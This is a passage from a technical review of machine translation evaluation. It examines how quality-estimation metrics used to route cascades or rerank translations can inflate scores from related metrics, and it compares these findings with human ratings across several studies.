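To check for bias that might remain after switching metrics, Farinhas and colleagues randomly drew 500 sources from each of the WMT24 English–Spanish and English–Japanese test sets. For each language pair, they hired one professional translator, a native speaker of the target language, through the freelancing site Upwork. Each translator worked 12 to 14 hours, about a minute and a half per source.

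The translator saw the source with both models' translations and rated each translation on a sliding scale from "nonsense" to "perfect meaning and grammar", which the paper reports as 0 to 100. If the translations were equally good, the translator could press a button to set both sliders to the same position. This format, called DA+SQM, is direct assessment with written descriptions of the quality levels.

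The translators rated both outputs for every source, and a cascade's output is always one of the two. The same 1,000 pairs of ratings therefore give a human score for any deferral rule at any deferral rate, without further rating.

Farinhas and colleagues compared each cascade with the 70B model using a paired permutation test, with a significance threshold of p = 0.01. The test estimates how often an average rating difference as large as the observed one would arise if the sign of the difference on each source were random. Cascades that averaged below 92.4 in English–Spanish, or below 92.9 in English–Japanese, were significantly worse than the 70B model. The cascades rose above those levels after deferring between 30% and 50% of inputs. Every cascade above those levels was significantly better than the 7B model.

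This is stronger evidence for routing than the MetricX results. The translators played no part in the routing, so the human curve should be largely free of inflation.

The human evaluation may not be completely free of this bias, because CometKiwi learned from ratings of the same general kind. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, cite evidence that direct assessment favours fluency over accurate meaning. If so, CometKiwi and the translators could both overrate a fluent mistranslation, and the cascade would keep it and score too highly as a result. The cascade paper's data can't show how large this effect is, but it is probably much smaller than the bias from scoring with CometKiwi itself.

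### Two break-even rates that measure different things

The cascade broke even at 50% to 60% on MetricX and at 30% to 50% on human ratings. The two ranges measure different things on different data, so the difference between them doesn't show that MetricX scored the cascade too low.

The MetricX range covers 11 language pairs and gives the deferral rates at which the cascade's average equals the 70B model's. The human range, 30% to 50%, covers two pairs and gives the rates at which a test on 500 sources no longer detects a difference. A cascade can pass that test while its average rating is still below the large model's, so the human averages must meet at a higher deferral rate. How much higher matters because deferring another 10% of inputs adds another 10% of the large model's compute. The paper's abstract gives 30% to 50% as the rate at which the cascade matches the larger model.

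A reader also cannot measure the inflation by comparing the cascade's gain on a metric with its gain on human ratings, because the paper never reports both for the same sources. It gives no CometKiwi score for the cascade, and it reports MetricX results only as averages over all 11 language pairs.

English–Japanese would have been an especially useful case. When Rei and colleagues tested the 2022 CometKiwi models against human scores, the rank correlation for this pair was between about 0.33 and 0.38, the lowest of the 12 pairs they tested. Noise in the human scores explains part of this, but routing with an estimator this weak should still produce a small true gain and a lot of inflation. If CometKiwi's scores overstate the quality of the cascade it routes, the effect should be visible in this pair.

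### What "not significantly different" can hide

A conventional significance test can show that two systems differ, but not that they are equal, a point Halsey (2025) makes for biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. If the test finds no significant difference between a cascade and the large model, the cascade may be as good, or 500 ratings may be too few to reveal that it is worse.

A small sample works in favour of the cascade here, because the case for it depends on finding no difference, whereas researchers usually hope to find one.

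Suppose the 70B model's average advantage in human ratings is t standard errors when translators rate n sources. A cascade that defers a random share η gives the same translation as the 70B model on every deferred source, so the two systems can only differ on the remaining 1 − η. Its average shortfall is then 1 − η times the full advantage, while the standard error shrinks only by a factor of √(1 − η). The shortfall is therefore about t√(1 − η) standard errors. At p = 0.01 the test needs about 2.58, so on average random deferral passes as "not significantly different" once

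η > 1 − (2.58/t)²

The value of t grows with the square root of the sample size. The next table uses an invented value, t = 3.5 at 500 sources. The actual value must have been above about 2.58 in both languages, because the 70B model was significantly better than the 7B model.

| Sources rated | t | Random deferral passes from |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1.75 | 0% |
| 250 | 2.47 | 0% |
| 500 | 3.50 | 46% |
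| 1,000 | 4.95 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 7.00 | 86% |

Random deferral truly matches the large model only when it defers 100% of inputs. With 500 sources, it would seem to match at 46%, within the range that Farinhas and colleagues report for CometKiwi. With 250 sources or fewer, the small model alone would seem to match the large one, so the apparent break-even rate would be zero.

The strict threshold of p = 0.01 also makes a claim of no difference easier to support, though it would be cautious for claiming a difference. At the more common p = 0.05, random deferral would need a rate of 69% to pass instead of 46%, and the cascade's break-even rate would probably rise too.

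In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi and colleagues compared pairs of translation systems on test sets of increasing size. The average difference in CometKiwi score stayed roughly the same, while the p-value fell steadily.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) concluded in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that the most typical design for human rating studies has too little statistical power to detect small differences between models. They estimated that even with automatic scores, a typical test set of 2,000 sentences would reveal a one-point BLEU difference only about 75% of the time. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) re-examined a claim that machine translation had reached human quality and warned that small samples can make a real difference look like a tie.

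More reassuringly, the cascades that passed were also significantly better than the 7B model. For random deferral, the gain over the small model is about t√η standard errors. Random deferral can pass both tests only if t√η is above 2.58 and t√(1 − η) is below it, which requires η to be more than 50%. Some CometKiwi cascades passed both at rates nearer 30%. The estimator must therefore have chosen better than chance on those 500 sources, unless the ratings differed much less on deferred sources than on kept ones, which seems unlikely.

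That evidence is indirect. The paper does not test whether CometKiwi beat random choice on human ratings, although a direct check would have been easy. Its plots of human ratings have no curve for random deferral, although its MetricX plots do.

Later summaries tend to lose these distinctions. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* cites the study as evidence that estimators can guide routing decisions, "reducing large model calls while maintaining quality". The human data support the claim about fewer calls, but they show only that any loss of quality was too small for this test to detect.

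### One translator per language

The ratings for each language pair came from one person, whose taste could affect the scores a lot. In one of the paper's examples, the writer of an English social media post promises to keep posting home baking because followers gobble it up. The English–Japanese translator gave the 7B model's version 100 points for sounding conversational and the 70B model's version 33 for being more formal. Another translator might have thought the formal version only slightly worse, or preferred it.

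Professional translators disagree a lot on scales like this. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professionals marked the errors in English–Japanese translations and then scored each translation from 0 to 100. In the main campaign, two translators scoring the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average. When the same translator scored a translation twice, the scores differed by 8 to 14 points. In a smaller campaign with other raters, the differences were 13 to 16 points between translators and about 6 points when the same translator scored twice.

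Random inconsistency averages out over many sources, but slowly. If the Upwork translators were as inconsistent as those in the main campaign, and their errors on the two translations were independent, their inconsistency alone would have added a standard error of about 0.5 to 0.8 points to the measured difference between the models. That would be a substantial part of the gap, since the paper plots both models' averages within a range of three points.

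The real figure was probably lower, because the translators saw both outputs together and could give them identical scores. Zouhar and colleagues found that scores for different models' outputs differed by 14.7 points on average when translators saw two on the same screen, and by 22.2 points when they saw one at a time. However, Kocmi and colleagues note in *Error Span Annotation* that DA+SQM scores have high variance and need more ratings per system to compensate.

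If a translator consistently prefers one model's style, rating another 5,000 sources will measure that preference more precisely rather than average it out. The permutation test doesn't account for this either, because it covers how the result might change with different sources but not with a different translator. Even two or three translators per language would have given some idea of how much the result depends on who did the rating.

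### Routing with one MetricX model and scoring with another

Farinhas and colleagues also replaced CometKiwi with two reference-free versions of MetricX-24, with 1.2 billion and 3.7 billion parameters. They scored these cascades with MetricX-23, a reference-based metric from the previous year. The cascades did well, but this result deserves less weight than the CometKiwi one. As Juraska and colleagues describe, MetricX-24 starts from the same pretrained language model as MetricX-23 and was trained on largely the same WMT ratings, plus one more year.

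MetricX-23 and MetricX-24 do not share every weakness. Juraska and colleagues tested both on deliberately damaged translations, using large versions that also took a reference translation as input. When part of a translation was missing, MetricX-23 scored the intact version higher only 58% of the time, compared with 96% for their main MetricX-24 model, whose training data included artificial examples of missing text. For duplicated translations, the figures were 38% and 99%. If MetricX-24 sends such a translation to the large model, MetricX-23 may not give the improved version a better score, so it could understate the cascade's gain on these errors. The more ordinary errors that both models learned from the same ratings are a bigger concern.

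A better check is possible because the paper scores both kinds of cascade on both families of metric and on human ratings.

| Routing metric | Scored with | Link between the two | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | MetricX-23 | common pool of ratings | matches the 70B model at 50–60% |
| CometKiwi | COMET | same family | main conclusions unchanged |
| MetricX-24 | MetricX-23 | same family | cascade also works well |
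| MetricX-24 | COMET | common pool of ratings | main conclusions unchanged |
| CometKiwi | human ratings | indirect, through training data | no significant difference at 30–50% |
| MetricX-24 | human ratings | indirect, through training data | benefit confirmed |

If a metric gives inflated scores to cascades routed by a related estimator, MetricX-24 routing should look better relative to CometKiwi routing when scored by MetricX-23 than when scored by COMET. A real difference in how well the two estimators route should appear on both metrics, so it cancels out in this comparison. Farinhas and colleagues plot the curves separately and do not make the comparison. They find that the conclusions stay the same, which rules out a bias large enough to overturn them but not a smaller one, such as a bias that moved the break-even rate by 10 percentage points.

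The human ratings are the best evidence that MetricX-24 routing works, with the same caveats about sample size and single translators. For CometKiwi routing, the reranking studies in the next section give some outside reason to trust the MetricX scores, since they find that those scores change little when the 2022 CometKiwi picks the outputs.

### The human oracle is inflated too

To estimate how much a better estimator could achieve, Farinhas and colleagues plotted an oracle that routes using the human ratings. At each deferral rate, it sends the large model the sources on which that model's rating exceeds the small model's by the most. The oracle curve rises well above both models, levels off, and then falls, because at high deferral rates the oracle must also defer sources on which the small model did better. The researchers conclude that there is significant room for improvement.

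But the oracle chooses translations using the same ratings that are then used to score it. If the translator rated the 70B model's version of a sentence 10 points too high, the oracle is more likely to choose that version, and the extra 10 points count towards the oracle's average. Likewise, the oracle chooses the conversational version of the baking post and gets 100 points for it, whether or not any other reader would agree with that rating.

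The reasoning behind the cascade formula also gives the size of this bias. Let σ_D² be the variance across sources of the difference between the two models' ratings, and σ_ν² the part of that variance that comes from rating error. If both parts are normal, then

oracle inflation = (σ_ν²/σ_D) φ(z_η)

There is no (1 − ρ) factor here because the oracle compares the two translations directly, and any error common to both ratings cancels in the difference.

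In the extreme case where the two models' translations were always equally good, any difference between their ratings would be error. If the translators rating them were as inconsistent as those in the *Contrastive ESA* main campaign, that error would have a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 18 points. An oracle deferring half the sources would then appear to gain 4 to 7 points from rating error alone. Farinhas and colleagues needed a scale reaching 97 to plot the oracle, compared with 94 for the ordinary cascades, so its apparent gain is similar in size.

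The calculation surely overstates the problem. The ratings average above 90 and stop at 100, so errors can't raise them much, and the translators could give equally good translations exactly the same score. Some of the oracle's gain must also be real, because the models make different mistakes. Still, rating error could account for much of the gain, and the true ceiling for a better estimator is lower than the curve shows. A simple fix would be to add a second translator, then choose with one person's ratings and score with the other's.

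### What the ratings could still show

In the February 2025 preprint, Farinhas and colleagues announced that they were releasing their code, all the translations and the human ratings. The conference version leaves out that announcement, though in the form that accompanies it, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, describe their translations and quality assessments as additions to the public test sets. CometKiwi is public as well. With those materials, someone could estimate the inflation without hiring any more translators:

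1. Score both models' translations of the 1,000 rated sources with CometKiwi.
2. Rebuild the cascade at each deferral rate and find its average on CometKiwi and on human ratings.
3. Express each gain over the 7B model as a share of the 70B model's full advantage on the same scale, since CometKiwi scores and human ratings use different units.
4. Compare the two shares.

If a cascade that defers 40% of inputs recovered 120% of the large model's advantage on CometKiwi but only 80% on human ratings, CometKiwi would overstate the cascade's gain by 40 percentage points. Adding MetricX scores for the same sources would show how much of this bias remains when a different metric does the scoring. The automatic and human break-even rates could then be calculated from the same data, using the same definition.

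One rating per translation is enough to estimate the human gain. Random rating errors are unrelated to which translations CometKiwi prefers, so they add noise to the estimate but don't bias it. They would be a problem for estimating the separate parts of the inflation formula, because rating error would look like metric error, making σ_e² too large, and would also distort ρ. Separating rating error from metric error would take repeated ratings of at least some translations.

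The estimate would be rough. If the 70B model's advantage is 3.5 standard errors, as in the sample-size table, then the advantage is uncertain by nearly 30%, and so is anything measured as a share of it. In the previous section's worked example, inflation came to 60% of the large model's advantage at a deferral rate of 50%. Inflation that large might well be visible, but inflation of 10% would not be.

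With the same files, one could also make the missing comparison with random deferral and compute a confidence interval for how far each cascade falls short of the 70B model. That interval would be more useful than "not significantly different", because an operator could see the largest quality loss consistent with the data. An operator could also use it to test for equivalence, that is, whether the loss is smaller than a limit chosen in advance.

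## How far do metrics overrate translations that a metric picked?

The cascade study can't show how much CometKiwi overrates the translations it keeps, but researchers have measured this effect in reranking. They scored the chosen translations with the metric that picked them, with other metrics and with human raters.

The bias should be larger in reranking than in a cascade, because the metric picks from many candidates for one sentence instead of making a single keep-or-defer decision. Reranking results are therefore most useful for showing which metrics make the same mistakes, and less useful for estimating how large the bias is in routing.

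### Choosing among 128 translations

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) made a broad comparison that still serves as a baseline. They sampled 128 translations of each source in 14 language pairs from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model now several generations old. Then they used each of more than a dozen metrics to pick one translation per source, by QE reranking for the quality estimators and MBR decoding for the reference-based metrics. They compared these picks with the output of greedy decoding, the ordinary method in which the model writes its most probable next token at every step.

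The table gives average scores over all 14 pairs. MetricX counts errors, so lower is better in that column and higher is better in the others. CometKiwi23-XXL is the largest of the scaled-up CometKiwi models, and MetricX-QE is MetricX run without a reference.

| Translation chosen by | CometKiwi23-XXL | CometKiwi22 | XCOMET-XXL | COMET22 | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 76.8 | 77.5 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 1.58 | 57.2 |
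| CometKiwi23-XXL | 85.5 | 78.7 | 86.6 | 85.2 | 1.43 | 51.7 |
| CometKiwi22 | 79.7 | 81.9 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 1.57 | 51.9 |
| MetricX-QE | 78.3 | 77.6 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 0.90 | 49.3 |
| COMET22 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 1.40 | 55.3 |

Choosing translations by their CometKiwi23-XXL score raised that score by 8.7 points. That increase alone means little, because the highest of 128 scores is bound to be high. XCOMET-XXL rose by 4.3 points, while COMET22 did not change and chrF fell by 5.5. XCOMET-XXL shares a pretrained model and much training data with CometKiwi23-XXL, while COMET22 uses a different underlying network, so sharing a model and data seems to matter more than sharing the COMET name.

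The CometKiwi22 row matters most for routing because Farinhas and colleagues used this estimator in their cascade. Picking the translation with the highest CometKiwi22 score out of 128 raised that score from 77.5 to 81.9, but barely changed the score from MetricX, the metric they used for evaluation. If the two metrics shared many errors, MetricX scores should have improved noticeably too. This gives some reassurance about the cascade's MetricX results, but nobody rated CometKiwi22's choices in this study. If those choices were worse than the greedy translations, even an unchanged MetricX score would overrate them.

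The results for the larger estimator are less reassuring. Its choices improved MetricX scores by 0.15 points, two thirds of the gap between the 7B and 70B models in the cascade study. MetricX-QE's choices improved MetricX scores by 0.68 points, three times that gap.

### What the raters found

To see which of these gains were real, Kovacs and colleagues collected MQM ratings for 400 sources in each of six language pairs: English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and Chinese into English. The same rater marked the errors in every system's translation of a given source, so differences between raters did not affect the comparison. Scores ran from 0 to 25, and lower scores were better.

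Choosing translations by a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding, and in four cases the raters found the chosen translations significantly worse. This happened with MetricX for Chinese–English and MetricX-QE for English–Malayalam. The other two cases involved AfriCOMET-QE and IndicCOMET, versions of COMET for African and Indian languages. Other neural metrics, including MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, had scored the same translations significantly above the greedy ones.

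For cost reasons, the raters saw CometKiwi23-XXL's choices only in English–German and Chinese–English. Kovacs and colleagues report seven combinations of language pair and text type, and the error score was higher than for greedy decoding in all of them. For example, it rose from 1.95 to 3.74 in English–German news and from 2.28 to 2.62 in Chinese–English user reviews. Only one of the seven differences was statistically significant on its own, but nothing in the ratings supports the 8.7-point gain on CometKiwi23-XXL or the 4.3-point gain on XCOMET-XXL.

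The ratings are limited because each translation had a single rater and all the candidates came from one model. They also reflect less badly on metrics in general than the headline result suggests, because metric scores still agreed somewhat with the ratings among the translations the raters saw. CometKiwi22's rank correlation with the ratings was positive in all six language pairs, though it ranged from 0.03 for English–Hausa to 0.27 for Chinese–English.

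### A parcel that had not shipped

One example from the study shows how a metric can pick a bad translation. A Chinese customer describes phoning a shop to ask whether an order has been sent. The next sentence roughly means that the seller says not yet, and it can go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding produced "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon." The rater marked one minor fluency problem.

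MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both picked a different candidate, in which the seller says "they don't have it in stock yet" but can ship it that afternoon. The English is smooth but wrong, since the Chinese text doesn't mention stock. The rater gave it 10 penalty points for inaccuracy and one for fluency. When Kovacs and colleagues scored this translation and the greedy one against a real reference, MetricX still gave the wrong one the better score, 0.259 errors compared with 0.659. XCOMET-XXL gave it a perfect 1.000 and the greedy translation 0.999.

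A different metric would have revealed this mistake. CometKiwi23-XXL scored the out-of-stock version at 0.70 and the greedy version at 0.83, and COMET22 also scored the greedy version higher. The translation CometKiwi23-XXL picked, which said the order was not ready yet, had no errors.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding with MetricX is prone to this because the metric compares candidates with one another without using the source, so a fluent mistake that appears in many of the samples looks like a consensus. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also suffered in most language pairs when estimators that do use the source picked the translations.

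### Studies in which people preferred the metric's choice

These results surprised Kovacs and colleagues, because earlier human evaluations, including one by some of the same researchers, had favoured reranking. That study, *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021), used MBR decoding with BLEURT to choose among 1,000 English–German candidates per sentence. It compared the chosen translations with those from beam search, a standard method that looks for a high-probability translation. The average error score given by professional translators was significantly lower with MBR decoding (1.661, against 2.030 for beam search), even though BLEU was almost nine points lower too. A fall in BLEU or chrF is therefore not good evidence that reranking has made translations worse.

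In the same study, using BLEURT to choose among a smaller translation model's candidates raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5 but lowered the human rating from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. Choosing by a quality estimator lowered the human rating even with the larger model. Choosing by the 2020 version of COMET-QE raised that metric's score from 36.0 to 60.6, while the human rating fell from 4.47 to 4.05. With the 2021 version, the rating fell to 3.44, yet the 2020 version still scored those translations above the beam-search output.

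Freitag and colleagues found that some of the translations the estimators chose had little or nothing to do with the source sentence. The researchers had sampled from the model's full distribution, so the pool contained some very bad translations, and overrating just one of them could lead an estimator to choose it. MBR decoding is partly protected against this because a translation unlike all the others gets a low average score.

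The warning about scoring with a related metric goes back to *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022), which examined the risk of optimising one metric and evaluating with a similar one. Fernandes and colleagues used COMET-QE to choose among up to 200 candidate translations, then scored the chosen ones with COMET, a related metric that uses reference translations. COMET scores rose on all four test sets, while average human ratings fell on all four, though on one by only 0.01. Human ratings fell most for English–Russian, from 3.62 to 3.25 on a five-point scale, as COMET rose from 0.536 to 0.621. In a second evaluation, annotators marked individual errors and found 80 critical errors in the reranked Russian translations, compared with 49 in the ordinary ones.

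BLEURT scores also rose on all four sets, even though BLEURT comes from a different group. Checking with a metric from outside the family would therefore not have revealed the problem here either.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that people once preferred reranked translations because older models often wrote awkwardly, and reranking with a metric could select a more fluent candidate. In their account, Gemini 1.0 Pro already wrote fluently, so there was less to gain, but reranking still did harm when it selected inaccurate candidates. Their ratings fit this explanation. Choosing by one metric tended to improve fluency in the high-resource languages and reduce accuracy in most pairs, and the raters scored the greedy translations above the professional references. They also checked whether unfamiliar kinds of text explained the results and found no clear pattern. The explanation is plausible,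 but it remains a hypothesis because they did not test an older model with the same raters.

### The baseline makes a difference

A later study found large gains in human scores when translations were selected with the same estimator that Farinhas and colleagues used for routing. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, generated up to 1,024 translations of each sentence with Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and kept the one that the 2022 CometKiwi scored highest. For English–Japanese, four bilingual annotators rated translations of 50 source sentences per model size on a scale from 0 to 100.

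| Model size (parameters) | One translation | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The human reference scored 73.5. Each model with reranking beat the next larger model without it. With only fifty sources, the gains of about five points for the two largest models are uncertain, but the gains for the smallest models are too large to dismiss. MetricX scores also improved in the English–Chinese results, from 2.53 errors to 2.14 for the largest model. Given the gains in human scores for Japanese, that improvement may well be real.

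Part of the disagreement with Kovacs and colleagues probably comes from the baseline. The "one translation" in this table is a random sample, drawn with the same settings as the other 1,023. Random sampling sometimes picks an unlikely word and spoils a sentence, which greedy decoding mostly avoids. Reranking can therefore clearly improve on a random sample and still be no better than the greedy translation. In the normal model used earlier, the true gain from reranking is also relative to the average candidate, so the winner need not beat a translation produced another way.

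Tan and colleagues also found that choosing by CometKiwi went badly wrong for English–Icelandic. Most of the Qwen models struggled with this pair and often produced text in other languages, including Chinese. For one passage about the oversight of jails, a single sample in garbled Icelandic scored 0.30 on CometKiwi, while the highest-scoring of 1,024 candidates scored 0.80 and was almost entirely in Chinese. CometKiwi's input contains the source and the translation but no label for the target language, so a decent Chinese translation can outscore a poor Icelandic one. As the number of candidates grew, scores rose steadily on all the neural metrics in the study, including those that use a reference, and fell only on the metrics that count matching words or characters.

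### Letting several metrics choose

If each metric has its own weaknesses, a translation that does well on many of them is less likely to have ranked highly because of one metric's error. Kovacs and colleagues tested this by ranking all 128 candidates with each metric and keeping the candidate with the best average rank. The raters preferred the result. The best combination used every metric whose licence allowed commercial use, from MetricX and COMET22 to BLEU and chrF. It beat greedy decoding significantly overall and was the best system in five of the six language pairs.

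Fernandes and colleagues had found something similar. Their second reranker combined four estimators with the translation model's own probability, using weights set to maximise COMET on separate data. On English–Russian it improved COMET by 0.108, compared with 0.085 for COMET-QE alone. Both gains are substantial, but people rated the combination's choices about the same as ordinary decoding and COMET-QE's choices clearly worse. However, the annotators who marked individual errors gave the combination a significantly better score than ordinary decoding.

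Using several metrics to choose a translation improves the choice but leaves fewer independent metrics to score the result. In the Kovacs study, ensembles tended to do best on the metrics they contained. They often beat single-metric selection on outside metrics too, but the evidence that they improved on greedy decoding comes from the raters.

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, try instead to remove noise from a single metric's scores. MBR decoding compares every candidate translation with every other, which produces a grid of scores. They keep only the one to three strongest patterns in this grid and discard the rest as noise before choosing a translation. With 256 English–German candidates, ordinary MBR decoding with BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 7.4 points. Keeping one pattern cut that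 gain to 6.3 points and slightly improved the score on each of the other five metrics.

Most of the gain on the selecting metric therefore survived. This would be expected if the metric makes the same mistake on many similar candidates, because the method keeps strong patterns, including repeated mistakes. Soetedjo and colleagues measure success mainly by whether other automatic metrics rise, but the COMET-QE results show that several metrics can rise together while people see a decline.

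### Competition rankings

The same problem affects competitions. The human ratings changed the order, as *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* had warned. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. In the human ranking, it tied with several others for 8th to 12th place in English–Japanese, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs.

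Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it with XCOMET-XXL and an LLM judge as the reward, and the automatic ranking used a smaller XCOMET and LLM judges of the same design. Kocmi and colleagues think this overlap may explain the drop. Training changes the model itself to suit the metric, which is a stronger form of selection than reranking, so we can't infer much from this case about how large the bias would be in a cascade. The metrics still had some value, since people also placed Shy-hunyuan-MT in the top group for some language pairs, including English–Korean.

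### What carries over to routing

The links between metrics should carry over roughly from reranking to cascades. If XCOMET-XXL overrates the translations that CometKiwi23-XXL picks from a pool, it probably also overrates those that a cascade keeps based on CometKiwi23-XXL scores. For the same reason, the weak link between CometKiwi22 and MetricX is reassuring for the main cascade experiment. But a reranker's choice depends only on errors that differ between translations of one sentence, whereas a cascade compares scores across sentences, so its choice also depends on errors that differ from sentence to sentence. Two metrics could share few errors of the first kind and more of the second.

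The same kinds of mistake can occur in a cascade. A small model could produce the out-of-stock sentence on its first attempt, and a cascade that routed on MetricX would probably keep it and then score it highly. A cascade that routed on CometKiwi could do the same with an answer in the wrong language. Developers can guard against that with little extra computation by running a language-identification program before the estimator, as the WMT25 organisers did when they looked for faulty outputs.

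The losses in human evaluation are less likely to carry over to a cascade, because it only returns one of two ordinary translations. A reranker can replace a sound greedy translation with a strange sample that the model would rarely produce. Even if its estimator is useless, a cascade does no worse on average than one that defers at random.

The bias should be much smaller in a cascade than in reranking. With the numbers from the earlier worked example, reranking 128 candidates as varied as the two models' outputs would inflate a score about 15 times as much as a cascade does at its peak. Dividing the reranking results by 15 therefore gives a very rough estimate for a cascade. MetricX-QE's choices gained 0.68 points on MetricX with no general improvement in the human ratings, so a cascade that routed on MetricX-QE might gain about 0.05 points from error alone. That is probably an underestimate,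 because samples from one model tend to resemble each other more than two models' outputs do. Even 0.05 points would noticeably shift the Tower cascade's break-even rate.

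## Does scoring with a different metric remove the bias?

Scoring a cascade with a second metric removes the bias only if the two metrics' errors are unrelated, which is hard to check without human ratings. In their study of metric interference, Pombal and colleagues looked for shared errors indirectly, by letting one metric influence a set of translations and checking how other metrics' scores changed.

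### Where routing fits

Pombal and colleagues call metric interference direct when the metric is used to choose among outputs at run time, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when it affects the model's weights, for instance through the selection of training data. They expect direct interference to distort evaluation more.

They did not test routing, but a cascade is a mild case of direct interference because the estimator's score decides whether the user gets the small model's translation or the large one's.

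Indirect interference can affect a cascade too. Pombal and colleagues cite the Tower-v2 work as an example of filtering training data with metrics, and Farinhas and colleagues built their main cascade from two Tower-v2 models. Both models may therefore tend to produce translations that score too highly on those metrics. If the scores of both models are inflated equally, the error does not add to the cascade's gain.

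### Training data chosen by a metric

To test indirect interference, Pombal and colleagues trained four copies of Gemma 2, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, on 80,000 sentence pairs each. They drew one training set at random from a pool of 10 million pairs. The other three contained the pairs that CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, respectively, scored highest without a reference. The metrics gave their top scores to very different pairs, and even the two most similar sets had only about 3% of their combined examples in common.

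These are the English–Chinese results, with lower scores better for MetricX:

| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 24.36 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.57 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 26.13 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 24.04 |

On each learned metric, the model trained on that metric's own selection scored best, but the bias was mild. On CometKiwi, for example, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection led the one trained on MetricX's by 0.9 points, compared with 5.2 over the one trained on a random selection.

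Even this mild effect is not consistent. The model trained on data selected with CometKiwi scored best on all nine metrics in the study, including xCOMET and MetricX, for German–English and Chinese–English, and on eight of the nine for English–German. For German–English, the model trained on data selected with MetricX scored worse on MetricX than the model trained on randomly selected data. Differences in how well each metric selects training data seem to have outweighed any self-preference.

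### Letting COMET or BLEURT choose the translation

Direct interference had clearer effects. Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 translations of each WMT23 source from Tower-v2 7B and used MBR decoding with COMET or BLEURT to pick one. The table gives the change in average score relative to greedy decoding.

| Language pair | COMET, when COMET chose | COMET, when BLEURT chose | MetricX errors, when COMET chose |
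|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +1.31 | +0.30 | −0.22 |
| German–English | +0.74 | +0.32 | −0.17 |
| Chinese–English | +0.74 | +0.13 | −0.11 |
| English–Chinese | +1.16 | −0.16 | −0.10 |

In three of the four language pairs, choosing translations with BLEURT also raised COMET scores, by roughly a fifth to two fifths as much as choosing with COMET did. Choosing with COMET improved MetricX scores in every pair. For English–Chinese, the 7B model reranked with COMET had an average MetricX error score of 1.30, compared with 1.36 for the 70B model with greedy decoding. With MetricX as the outside check, reranking appears to lift the small model above the large one. That may be true, but nobody rated these translations, so some or all of the advantage could come from errors that COMET and MetricX share.

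The averages hide differences between individual translations, so Pombal and colleagues also looked at English–Chinese translations one by one. They first compared greedy translations by the 7B and 70B models, which no metric had influenced. COMET and chrF agreed on which was better for more than 70% of sources. When they used COMET to choose the 7B model's translations, the two metrics agreed on whether these improved on the greedy ones for only around 63% of sources. For about a third of sources, COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points on average. Between two ordinary systems, a difference that large would mean people preferred the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

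BLEURT's choices shifted COMET relative to chrF in the same way, though less strongly. Pombal and colleagues conclude that a metric spuriously correlated with the interfering one is "potentially just as misleading" for evaluation, but their averages support a weaker claim. BLEURT's choices lowered the average COMET score for English–Chinese, so an evaluator using COMET would have seen no improvement.

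In this case, the distortion is visible only by comparison with chrF, which fell by more than four points. But a lower score on a metric like chrF does not necessarily mean a worse translation, as Freitag and colleagues found with BLEU. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that such metrics may be biased against the chosen translations, and leave open how much of the disagreement between metrics is real.

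A comparison with human scores avoids this problem. One such comparison, for English–Chinese at WMT24, was between GPT-4, the best system according to the human raters, and Tower-v2 70B, which had used COMET for MBR decoding. It measured each one's advantage over four systems known not to have used COMET, on both COMET and human scores. COMET's scores for Tower were too high relative to the human scores, just as they had been relative to chrF. But GPT-4 and Tower differ in much more than decoding, so COMET might have favoured Tower's style even without reranking.

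Pombal and colleagues tested two LLM judges on Chinese–English translation, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, and both behaved much like the other metrics. Selecting translations with Prometheus raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78. Selecting with InstructScore also raised its own score and lowered COMET. Selecting with either judge slightly raised the other's score as well, so scoring with the other judge would have shown an improvement that COMET and chrF both contradicted.

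### How close are CometKiwi and MetricX?

For the cascade study, the important relationship is between CometKiwi and MetricX. Pombal and colleagues measured how closely metrics agree when ranking Chinese translations of the same English source. CometKiwi's correlation was 0.56 with COMET, a related metric, 0.52 with the reference-based version of MetricX, 0.62 with the reference-free version, and 0.35 with chrF.

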